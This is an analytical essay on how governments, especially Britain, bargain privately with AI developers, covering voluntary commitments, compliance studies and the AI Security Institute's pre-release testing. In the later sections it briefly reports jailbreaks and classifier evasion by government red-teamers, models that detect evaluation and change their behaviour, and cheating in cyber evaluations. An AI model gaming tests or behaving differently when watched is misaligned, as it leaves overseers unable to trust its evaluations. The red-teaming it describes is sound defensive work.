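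A company can also weaken the threat of a law by improving its behaviour before talks begin. Suppose a developer adopts a standard of 2 on its own, at a cost of 4, and legislators then lose interest, so the probability of a law falls from 0.25 to 0.10. If the developer refuses to go further, it has a 10 percent chance of paying 100 and a 90 percent chance of paying 4, for an expected cost of 13.6. The strictest standard it will accept is now about 3.7, down from 5. In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, this kind of self-regulation makes society worse off if the regulator then negotiates a voluntary agreement, but better off if the regulator can only legislate. A developer's own safety policy can therefore improve safety and still leave the public with less than a negotiation would have achieved without it.

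Most voluntary agreements on pollution were not legally binding, and a memorandum of understanding with an AI developer normally isn't either. Glachant notes that a firm may sign one just to postpone a law, with no intention of complying. Suppose a developer that breaks its promise faces an expected cost of 25 next year, but gives next year's costs half the weight of this year's. It will keep only promises that cost 12.5 or less, which corresponds to a stringency of about 3.5. It could agree to a stringency of 5, break the agreement, and still be better off. The temptation is probably strong in AI, where a developer can release several models during a one-year delay.

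A government may also choose a voluntary agreement because it has no real threat to make. Lyon (2000) argued in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* that such agreements may be weak tools that governments use when political opposition rules out environmental taxes. A long list of voluntary commitments from AI developers is therefore not good evidence that governments have much leverage over them.

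### Who is locked in after the money is spent

Bargaining positions change once one side has spent money it can't recover. In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon described this happening to companies that extracted oil and minerals abroad. Before a company invested, it could choose another country, so governments offered it generous terms. Once it had built a mine, it couldn't move the mine, so governments demanded higher taxes or a share of the business. Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain.

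The economist Oliver Williamson studied the same problem in contracts between companies, notably in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985). If one party has paid for something that is worth much less outside the relationship, the other can use this to demand better terms, which economists call hold-up.

Suppose a company plans to spend £2 billion on a data centre that will earn £2.6 billion after running costs. It would cancel the project if it expected new safety conditions to cost more than £0.6 billion. Once it has built the data centre, it could get only £0.8 billion by closing it and selling the equipment. It would then keep the site open even if the conditions cost £1.7 billion, because it would still earn £0.9 billion. Investors can foresee this and may ask for guarantees before they build.

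Governments probably gain less bargaining power after a company builds an AI data centre than they did after one built a mine. Chips are a large part of a data centre's cost, and the company can move or resell them. They also go out of date quickly, so the company soon has to decide whether to invest again, which gives the government a reason to keep it happy. The company tied to the site may also not be the AI developer. If Stargate UK had opened, ministers could have put pressure on Nscale, the site's operator, but OpenAI could have moved its work elsewhere more easily than Nscale could.

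A ministry that adopts a model gets locked in, because switching takes time and money. In the Nash example, a state with a second supplier had an outside option of 30 and got 45 from the deal. If the burden of switching reduces that outside option by 20, to 10, the state gets only 35. A ministry therefore has more leverage before it adopts a model, so it should ask for testing access or incident reports before it signs the contract. It can keep some of this leverage by having a second model ready to use, although this costs money.

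### Reputation, divided governments and small requests

These models treat safety as a cost that a developer would rather avoid. But many people who work at AI developers want their systems to be safe, and a good reputation may bring customers. Cavaliere (1999), in *Self-Enforcing Voluntary Agreements and Environmental Reputation*, showed how a firm could gain by doing more for the environment than the rules required, if it sold to the same consumers repeatedly and wanted a good name. Firms may also want to please staff or attract investors.

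The models can account for this by defining zero stringency as whatever the company would have done for its own reasons. A standard of 5 then means 5 units beyond that. In practice, outsiders rarely know what the company would have done.

Companies also have strategic reasons for good behaviour. *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*, from the Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, contrasts two cases from the chemical industry. The Chemical Manufacturers Association used environmental improvements to discourage new rules that would have raised the whole industry's costs, while DuPont used them to encourage rules that would raise its rivals' costs. An AI developer that asks for strict safety rules may want to protect the public, burden its competitors, or both. The rules might still be good, but they would be poor evidence that government pressure had worked.

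Different parts of a government may want different things. A business minister may want a data centre while a security minister wants testing access, and a developer can deal with whichever is more accommodating. Hansen (1997), in *Environmental Regulation through Voluntary Agreements*, treated regulators and legislators as separate actors and found that the resulting agreements could leave society worse off. Giving the legislature a veto made bad agreements less likely, which is a reason to worry about private talks that parliament never sees. Division can also help a government, because an official can credibly warn that parliament will act more harshly if the talks fail. Companies disagree internally too, and safety staff may use a government's request to win an argument with their managers.

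When a government negotiates with several companies together, their joint accord may contain only what the most reluctant signatory will accept. In *A Bargaining Model of Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Manzini, 2000), the firm most hostile to regulation essentially determined the outcome. Segerson and Miceli also found that an agreement was less likely when firms could benefit from it while leaving others to do the work. A government may therefore get more from a cooperative developer by negotiating with it alone.

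A weak government can still win changes that do little harm to the developer's interests. With only a 4 percent chance of a law, the developer in the earlier example would accept any request that made it lose no more than 4, even if the request was worth 50 to the government. Fixing a flaw that government testers have found may be such a request. A short test before release may seem just as minor, but the developer can lose a lot if the test delays its model when a rival is about to release one. Since a government with weak leverage can win small changes, a change that makes the developer lose a lot is better evidence of strong leverage.

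### Conditions for success

The following conditions should make private pressure more likely to succeed. A government doesn't need all of them, but it should need more of them for requests that cost the developer more. If governments often won expensive changes while meeting almost none of these conditions, the theory would be wrong or incomplete.

1. The request costs the developer little, including any delay to a release and any sales it would lose to rivals.
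2. The government has another supplier or investor that the same home state can't block.
3. The developer wants something from the government that it can't easily get elsewhere.
4. The developer expects a law or another costly response if it refuses, and believes that ministers would accept the economic damage.
5. The government makes the request before it comes to rely on the model, or after the developer itself has made an investment it can't recover.
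6. The home state supports the request, or at least doesn't obstruct it.
7. The officials who make the request can also decide whether the developer gets what it wants.
8. The government can check whether the developer has kept its promise, and can respond quickly if it hasn't.

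## What private talks produce and how the promises are checked

Governments and developers usually publish the result of their private talks in a short text. The text helps a government only if somebody can check whether the company keeps its promises, and most of the texts from 2023 to 2026 leave the checking largely to the company.

### Who opens the talks and who writes the text

Talks can start at several levels of government. A prime minister can call a chief executive, as Burnham did in November 2026, and can offer public contracts, infrastructure or a place at a summit. AISI's staff deal with a developer's researchers and can offer them skilled testers. Security agencies have information that companies want about hackers.

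King Charles opened the talks in September 2026 by inviting AI executives to Dumfries House, a stately home in Scotland. He is head of state but can't pass a law or award a contract, so he could offer little except prestige. Andrew Rogoyski of the Surrey Institute for People-Centred AI thought this helped, along with Britain's position outside the race between the United States and China, according to the Associated Press's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that works on transatlantic relations, then ran what IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) calls "confidential discussions". These produced the ten Dumfries House Principles, which the King launched at Buckingham Palace on 4 December.

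The White House accord of 29 September 2026 seems to have started with a developer. According to Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, the idea came from a conversation that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had at a state dinner the week before. NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026), which summarised Gold's report, gave more detail. Zuckerberg sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, and they discussed their concerns about AI regulation. Zuckerberg then spoke to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, about principles that the big companies could all accept. He sent other executives a draft before they met President Trump, and Huang helped win their support.

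This account relies on an unnamed source, so some details may be wrong. If it is broadly right, the accord is poor evidence that governments can extract promises from developers, because the companies wrote the promises themselves. The accord looks more like the early self-regulation that Fleckinger and Glachant modelled. The White House may still have had some influence, since the executives knew they were about to meet the president and would want something to show him.

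Private drafting also leaves some companies out. In August 2026 the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others about the rules for frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller laboratories were unhappy that the government kept the rules private. Unless these laboratories can see the rules, they can't argue against any parts that favor their larger rivals.

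Outsiders saw the final text of the accord, the Dumfries principles and Britain's memoranda of understanding, but not the drafts, so they can't tell whether a weak clause was all a government could get or all it wanted. The Dumfries talks were slightly more open, because the public knew about the September meeting and what the King had said there. The White House published the accord when the companies signed it, and issued a statement after meeting them again on 3 December.

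### What the companies promised

Britain signed memoranda with Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in December. All three combine security with other cooperation. Anthropic agreed to explore how its Claude models could improve public services and to work with AISI on capabilities and security risks. OpenAI agreed to explore investment in British infrastructure and to share technical information with AISI. Google DeepMind offered British scientists priority access to some of its scientific models and agreed to do safety research with AISI, for example on monitoring how a model reasons.

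Promises like these would be hard to break. OpenAI could pause Stargate UK in April 2026 without breaking its memorandum, because it had only agreed to explore investing. None of the memoranda sets a standard that a model must meet before release. They may still be useful, because they give officials a reason to keep talking to a company and something to point to if it stops cooperating.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Britain and South Korea announced at the Seoul summit in May 2024, are much more demanding. Sixteen companies signed at first, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would define the thresholds beyond which a model's risks are intolerable and explain how the company would keep the risks below them. Each company also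 promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it couldn't keep below the thresholds.

Keeping that last promise could mean giving up a company's next product, a bigger sacrifice than any other promise in these texts would require. However, each company sets its own thresholds, so it can avoid that sacrifice by setting them high. The Seoul text also favours home governments, which it gives as an example of the "trusted actors" with whom companies should share details too sensitive to publish. The home government is usually the US government. Britain helped to run the summit, but AISI still has to persuade each company to treat it as a trusted actor too.

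The White House accord is a single page. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quoted most of it, including four "layers of controls and audits" that each company promised to set up:

1. Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that stop models from hacking or getting into systems in unintended ways.
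2. An internal team that makes sure these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls from outside.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor.

The signatories will also meet regularly to agree on standards. Kumari noted in *US AI accord* that the accord does not create a common auditor appointed by the government or specify a testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, whose reports go to the company's board. None of the four layers includes a promise to publish the auditor's findings or show them to the government.

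Stan (2026) reported in *‘This is a start’* that Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign. Both later sent people to Buckingham Palace for the launch of the Dumfries principles, which are less demanding.

Some of the Dumfries principles are specific enough to judge a company by. One is that humans must make any decision to kill someone, convict them, or deny them care or liberty, and that a ceremonial sign-off doesn't count. A company that sold a hospital a system for refusing treatment automatically would clearly violate it. Others, such as the principle that AI should be "safe, honest and transparent by design", are too broad for this. The principles also call for international agreement on red lines for biological weapons, AI that copies itself, and attacks on critical systems. Governments would have to negotiate that agreement, so a company can support the principle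 without changing anything it does.

Reports differ on whether the companies signed the principles. LaCasse, citing the BBC, called them signatories in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. According to Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026), the companies helped draft the principles and agreed to them, but none formally signed. Royal sources told a news agency that the companies' help and their attendance at the palace showed voluntary support. The disagreement matters little in practice because the principles include no enforcement or duty to report.

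### Deadlines, checks and penalties

The accord had no deadlines when the companies signed it. They agreed on some with the administration's AI task force on 3 December 2026, according to a White House statement quoted by Reuters. By 31 December each company should form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls. The commitment on the board committee is weaker, since each company "will aim to" have it meet by 31 January to review compliance.

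LaCasse described these deadlines as binding, but also reported that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses one. The White House's own wording is better evidence, and it doesn't support calling the board committee's deadline binding. A company whose committee first met in March could say it had aimed for January.

Outsiders will be able to check some of this. A company can name its auditor, and reporters can ask companies that don't. They will find it much harder to learn whether the auditor saw the strongest internal models, had enough time, or found problems that the company then ignored. Even an auditor with full access may struggle, because recent models can detect when someone is evaluating them and change their behaviour (Rost, 2026, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*).

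Trump told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Rivals watch each other closely, but they can't inspect each other's laboratories. They also all want to avoid regulation, which gives them a reason to keep quiet about a failure that might lead to a law.

The task force might help police the accord. Trump announced the task force on 4 October under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* found that nothing released by then gave it a role in enforcing the accord. By December it was setting dates with the companies, so it had some part in following up, but no known power to impose penalties. It is also due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's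 *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Counted from 4 October, that is 1 February 2027, the day after the accord's last deadline. The report would be an obvious place to say which companies had met their deadlines, but its stated subject doesn't require this.

A company that lied about its compliance might still be in legal trouble, because the US Federal Trade Commission can act against businesses that deceive consumers. A false claim to have an independent auditor might qualify as deception. But the penalty would be for the false claim, so a company that openly dropped its auditor would be much safer.

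Rost uses a definition of accountability that requires somebody to be able to see what a company does, make it explain itself, and impose consequences if the explanation isn't good enough. Under the accord, a company's own board can do all three. The task force can at least call the companies to a meeting and ask questions. The public sees only what the companies and the White House choose to release. Dependent states such as Britain and Canada are in much the same position as the public, since the accord gives foreign governments no role.

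The table also includes the White House commitments of 2023, because researchers have studied afterwards whether companies kept them.

| Text | Main safety duty | Deadline | Who checks | Penalty | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Test models, protect weights, share and publish information about risks | None | Nobody in particular | None | Lapse once regulations cover the same issues |
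| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Publish a safety framework with risk thresholds, and hold back models that can't stay below them | February 2025 for the framework | The company; readers of the framework; trusted actors for sensitive details | None | No procedure; a company can stop |
| British memoranda, 2025 | Share information and do research with AISI | None for the safety work | The two parties | None | Either side can stop cooperating |
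| White House accord, 2026 | Four layers of controls and audits | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027, added later | Internal team, an auditor of the company's choice, and its board | None known | No procedure; a company can stop |
| Dumfries House Principles, 2026 | Broad principles on safety and human control | None | Nobody | None | Nothing to leave |

### Did companies keep their 2023 promises?

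The most detailed check of any of these texts is Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They scored 16 companies. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had made the commitments in July 2023, eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. There were eight commitments:

1. Red-team models, using both staff and outsiders.
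2. Share information about risks with other companies and governments.
3. Protect unreleased model weights.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report vulnerabilities.
5. Help people to recognise AI-generated content, for example with watermarks.
6. Publish reports on models' capabilities, limitations and safety.
7. Research risks to society.
8. Use AI to help with society's greatest challenges.

The White House had not said what would count as keeping any of the commitments, so the researchers had to write a test. They broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording. For example, they split the seventh commitment into four indicators, covering whether a company empowered its trust and safety teams, advanced safety research, took steps to advance privacy and took steps to protect children. They split each of the others into two to seven indicators.

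This made 480 combinations of company and indicator. For each one, the researchers looked through documents the company had published by the end of 2024, such as technical reports, safety policies and blog posts. They used an AI search tool to find more documents, which they read themselves. A company got a 1 if its documents showed it had done what the indicator described, and a 0 otherwise. The researchers ignored leaks and press reports, so each company could influence its score by deciding what to publish.

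The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI did best with 83 percent and Apple worst with 13 percent, though Apple had made the commitments only about five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum got the six highest scores, all at least 60 percent. Belonging to the forum may encourage good practice, or the companies that join such bodies may be the ones with the staff to write safety documents.

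Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent. Eleven of the 16 scored zero: Adobe, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Some of them had little to protect, because they mostly don't develop models. Wang and colleagues argue that governments should write different commitments for different kinds of company.

The 53 percent figure is based on what companies wrote about themselves, so it is not the share of promises they kept. A 0 can mean that a company did nothing or that it did the work and published nothing about it. Only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, included a promise to publish, so it is the only one a company breaks by publishing nothing. Relying on companies' own accounts can also make the scores too generous, and yes-or-no scoring can give a careful programme the same mark as a minimal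 one.

The original text was also loose about which models it covered. In July 2023 the commitments applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4 and every other model then available. A company that released a slightly weaker model could have argued that they didn't apply to it. By September the White House had changed the text to cover models more powerful than the most advanced one the company itself had produced.

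The study can't show that the commitments changed anything either. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies should publish a report six months after making a commitment, listing what they did to meet each part and what they would have done anyway. A company might not be honest about the latter, but a missing report would be easy to notice.

Outsiders checking the Seoul commitments have mostly looked at the companies' safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The scores ran from 8 to 35 percent. These are much lower than the White House scores, but the two studies measured different things. Stelling and colleagues compared the frameworks with good practice in other industries, which the companies had never promised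 to match, so a company could publish a poor framework on time and still have kept that part of its word. To test the most important Seoul promise, outsiders would need to know whether a company had ever found a model above its own threshold and released it anyway. Only the company and perhaps a few government testers could know that.

### Can developers set and grade their own duties?

Critics object that companies wrote these duties, decide what they mean and report on their own performance. After the White House accord, Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks, Duball reported. Rost suggests that voluntary commitments are voluntary because the laboratories designed them that way.

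Defenders reply that a voluntary text is a beginning. It lets companies try different methods before a legislature picks one, and companies can follow it in several countries with different laws. The people who negotiate it also get to know each other. According to Freedom Bunker, King Charles hoped that the relationships formed during the Dumfries talks would help put the principles into practice faster. Defenders can also point out that the accord's signatories accepted that it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time.

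The promise to protect model weights is a good test of both arguments because it dates from 2023 and researchers have scored companies on it. The companies promised to invest in cybersecurity and in safeguards against insiders stealing unreleased weights. The White House set no minimum, so a company could keep the promise by spending almost any amount.

The scores support the critics' complaint that outsiders can't check. The 16 companies could have earned 48 points between them on the three indicators for this promise. Their average of 17 percent means they earned about 8, all of which went to Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other companies may have protected their weights well, and they have a good reason not to publish details that would help a thief. But a company could confirm that it has a programme for detecting insider threats without explaining how it works,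 and Wang and colleagues think most companies could disclose more without weakening their security.

Later events give more support to the defenders of voluntary promises. The Seoul text repeated the promise to protect unreleased model weights in 2024, in almost the same words. California's Senate Bill 53 then required large frontier developers to publish how they secure those weights, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation. The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for models with systemic risk. A vague promise had become a legal duty in two places in little more than two years. Legislators had their own reasons to worry about theft, so the voluntary texts may not have caused this. But they probably made it easier, because companies could hardly object in public to a duty they had already accepted.

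Not every government has made the promise to protect model weights a legal requirement. None of the four layers in the White House accord mentions the theft of weights, and Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI. Britain helped to put the promise into the Seoul text but has no equivalent law. A British minister who wants to know how well an American company guards its weights can ask the company or read what California requires it to publish.

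## Britain's access to models before release

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests many of the strongest American models before their public release, because the developers have agreed to let it. The tests have led companies to repair their safeguards, but no British law guarantees that the testing will continue. In September 2026 AISI reportedly lost early access to some new models because the White House wanted American testers to go first.

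AISI grew out of a meeting at 10 Downing Street in 2023 between Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak later recalled that the pace of development had surprised even them, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report. He announced the institute that November at the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety. In February 2025 the government changed its name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would concentrate on serious security risks and not on bias or freedom of speech.

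### How the tests work

Each company decides what to give AISI and when. AISI's testers examine what a model could do for a criminal or a hostile state, and whether its safeguards would hinder such use. They may run a model without safeguards to measure its abilities, as they did with the OpenAI models that broke into their simulated network. They test the safeguards by attacking a version that has them.

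The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a longer reprint of the New York Times report, describes an attack in the spring of 2026. Four testers asked a chatbot for help with making a biological weapon. When it refused, they used a program to send it thousands of prompts, and it eventually answered. AISI had about 100 staff at the time, from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. They had found major safety gaps in every leading model they had tested.

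OpenAI and Anthropic have let these testers see much more than a customer can. In 2025 they provided versions of their models without some of the usual protections, early versions of new safeguards, and internal information about how the safeguards worked. Testers who know how a filter works can spend less time guessing where it is weak. Whittaker writes in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that AISI does this work to teach governments about AI's risks and to help developers secure their systems.

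When the testers break a safeguard, they tell the company. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, said developers then try to fix the problem and report back.

A developer can also leave a flaw that AISI reports unfixed, release a model that AISI thinks is unsafe, or decline to share its next model. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which Byrne chairs, warned in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee early access, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about safety.

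Tests can be unreliable even with generous access. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported finding cheating in all its evaluations of models' cyber capabilities. Testers therefore have to work out whether a high score reflects real skill or a shortcut.

### Safeguards that changed after AISI's tests

The clearest examples come from accounts that Anthropic and OpenAI published in the autumn of 2025. AISI and CAISI had both attacked the classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which Anthropic released in May and August that year. A classifier is a separate program that checks what users ask and what the model answers. The testers found a way to disguise harmful conversations so that the classifiers missed them. Anthropic said the discovery led it to restructure its safeguards against the whole class of attack. It also repaired another weakness the testers had found in an earlier version.

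OpenAI described a larger number of smaller repairs. In May 2025 AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those on GPT-5 and on ChatGPT Agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer. AISI sent the company more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led OpenAI to fix its software, and others led it to change how it enforced its policies or to train its classifiers further.

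The evidence from 2026 is less specific. Davies's team broke the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and got it to give hacking tips. He said that companies try to fix what his team finds, but didn't describe a fix for this case. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* looked at system cards, in which developers describe a model's safety tests. The cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models listed several vulnerabilities that AISI had found and none that CAISI had found. This suggests that AISI's work was useful, although the companies may have left out some of CAISI's findings.

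The 2025 cases are good evidence that government testers changed what developers did, because the companies themselves linked specific fixes to the testers' findings. But the companies chose what to publish, and their own staff might have found the same flaws later. The fixes also served the companies' interests, and none of these accounts describes a company cancelling a model because of AISI.

### The first complaints about access

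At first AISI got less access than ministers wanted. In June 2023 Sunak said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would give Britain "early or priority access" to models for research and safety. A company could give priority access without sharing anything before release. By the Bletchley Park summit that November, governments were explicitly discussing tests before release.

In February 2024 the Financial Times reported that developers wanted to know how long tests by Britain's AI Safety Institute (AISI) would take and what would happen afterwards. Politico reported in April that OpenAI and Meta were about to release new models without letting AISI test them first. Anthropic had released models that way in March. Only Google DeepMind had allowed some testing before a full release. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that testing before release was a nice idea but very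 difficult to do.

Politico relied on unnamed sources, but its account fits the AI Security Institute's (AISI's) own work. AISI's first technical results, published in May 2024, came from models that were already public. The lack of access to unreleased models was a serious problem because AISI had few other methods. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* noted that within half a year of the promise, testing models had become the main approach of Britain's institute and similar bodies.

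Access improved later that year. AISI and its American counterpart tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published the results in November and December respectively. According to Raconteur, these were still the only two popular models with published AISI performance tests some time after the institute changed its name. It isn't clear why the companies became more willing, but they may just have needed time to agree on the practical details.

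Google faced a similar complaint in 2025. It published its first, brief safety document 22 days after releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro. A longer one in late April mentioned outside testers but didn't name them. In August, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its safety promises. Google DeepMind then gave AISI early access to Gemini 3, which came out in November. The public complaint may have helped, but the company was also negotiating its memorandum with Britain around that time.

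In January 2026 an MP asked whether other developers had given AISI the same access to their latest models. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on such tests (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). This policy may help keep developers' trust, but it also means Parliament may not notice when a company stops cooperating.

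### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

Britain's access looked secure in the spring of 2026. In April, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. Ministers used the findings in an open letter warning businesses about cyberattacks, according to Wiggin. ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reported that many other countries wanted to learn from AISI. In June, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister told Parliament that AISI had early access because developers respected it.

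On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI. The model had relaxed safeguards, and only approved partners could use it, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. ITPro called this the first time AISI had missed testing an Anthropic model before release, but that conflicts with Politico's 2024 report. The Financial Times, which broke the story, reported that British officials were concerned about a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) described fears in Britain that only the US government would get to review frontier models.

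Anthropic gave AISI no explanation, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit, but it may not have had much choice. When the Commerce Department lifted its June export directive, Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations and Anthropic agreed to coordinate with the US government on future models, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. When Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1, it wrote that it was working with the US government to give foreign partners access as quickly as possible, Stan reported. Anthropic therefore seems more likely to have been waiting for permission than to have lost interest in British tests.

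Ed Davey, the leader of the Liberal Democrats, raised the matter at Prime Minister's Questions on 9 September. Burnham replied that AI posed risks to national security but could also help keep Britain safe. His answer, as quoted in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, didn't mention Anthropic.

Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, gave MPs more detail in a letter to Byrne. He wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1, so the company had not singled AISI out. He also wrote that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, Kelly reported. The quoted passages contain no complaint about Anthropic, and de Zoete said AISI talked with the company every day.

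On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security. A senior official told Politico that the companies were American and that the policy had applied to every new frontier model. The White House wanted to make American systems secure before partners received the models. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. AISI's early test of GPT-6 Astra could fit this policy if American testers had finished with that model first.

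### Access returns in October

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed its policy. The next day Narayan, who by then had a seat at the Cabinet table, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models. He named only one, Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The White House had reportedly made its request to OpenAI and Anthropic, so this example didn't show that their models were available again.

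The Indian Express, carrying a Reuters report, noted that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes Narayan as saying that Britain had been working to "retain" access, a word that let Narayan avoid admitting any loss. AISI's December results for GPT-6.2 Astra are better evidence of OpenAI's cooperation, because the testers ran the model without its usual safeguards. The results don't show whether AISI had the model before release, and it remains unclear whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1.

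Bloomberg asked Narayan how long the arrangement would last. He was confident that AISI would be able to test the latest models, but said that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

### Why did Washington change its position?

Several explanations for the reversal are plausible, and more than one could be true. They predict different things:

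| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Narayan's lobbying | He asked for the change before it happened, and Britain got better treatment than allies that didn't ask |
| The King's meeting | Executives who attended went on to press Washington for a change |
| Press exposure | The policy changed soon after it became public, and officials were uncomfortable defending it |
| A change of policy in Washington | Other allies got access too, and related American policies moved in the same direction |
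| The American review ended | AISI will have to wait again whenever a new model comes out |

The Telegraph wrote that Narayan had lobbied for the reversal. He said Britain had spent weeks working with the US government and developers, from the King's gathering at Dumfries House to the United Nations General Assembly in New York. Burnham and Trump also met in New York on 22 September, so Narayan may not have been the most important British lobbyist. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* cites a Politico writer's view that Narayan has kept a good reputation with the industry. We don't know what Narayan offered, who in Washington listened to him, or whether countries such as Canada and Japan got the same treatment.

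Narayan credited the King's meeting with starting conversations between ministers and executives and securing the breakthrough. The meeting's effect is hard to separate from Narayan's own lobbying, which he could do there. The meeting would have had a separate effect if the executives had afterwards told the White House that they wanted AISI's tests, but there is no public evidence that they did. A minister also has obvious reasons to be generous in thanking the King.

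The timing is mixed evidence that press exposure led to the reversal. AISI still lacked Mythos 5.1 more than two weeks after the Financial Times story, when Politico revealed that the White House wanted to hold back other models too. The Telegraph reported the reversal 17 days after Politico's story. The Financial Times story had put pressure on Anthropic, which may not have been free to help, whereas Politico's put pressure on the White House. But the official who spoke to Politico defended the policy and showed no embarrassment. Publicity probably had more effect in London, where it led to questions in Parliament and made the problem harder for ministers to ignore.

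American policy was also changing in those 17 days. Six companies signed the White House accord, Trump announced his AI task force, and on 9 October the task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models. The administration was taking more interest in oversight, but none of these steps gave foreign testers a role, and Trump was still rejecting international guardrails.

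Access could also have returned without any change of policy, because American testers had finished their work. The official had said that partners would get the models after the US had secured its own systems. Bloomberg and the Telegraph both described a reversal, which is evidence against this explanation. The next few releases would be a better test, especially if AISI received a model during the American review.

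Lobbying by Narayan and his colleagues probably helped, because they are known to have asked for the change and it followed within weeks. But most of the evidence comes from people who would like the credit. Only an account of the decision from inside the White House could show how much the lobbying mattered.

### AISI's letter of 29 November

Seven weeks after Narayan's announcement, AISI's directors warned Burnham that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them. The warning appears in De Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), as reported by Inc. Russia. Even with access before release, governments could therefore be very late to learn what AI can do. A test just before release would also come too late to prevent an accident inside a laboratory months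 earlier.

The directors were especially worried about companies using AI to build better AI. The average OpenAI researcher was supervising AI agents that did nearly six eight-hour days of work every day, up from about half a day's work at the start of the year. If AI produces more code and experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to check them. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the directors wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence these techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems.

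They also acknowledged how uncertain this was. Shortages of computing power or training data could slow progress, and many of their figures came from the developers' own estimates. AISI depends on developers for the models it tests and for much of its information about what happens inside their laboratories.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) said it would publish draft voluntary standards within weeks. They would cover how companies monitor frontier models, how open they are about automated research, and how they manage risks. AISI's *Technical primer*, published the same day as the letter, discusses what developers could do and what evidence would help governments keep track of automated research.

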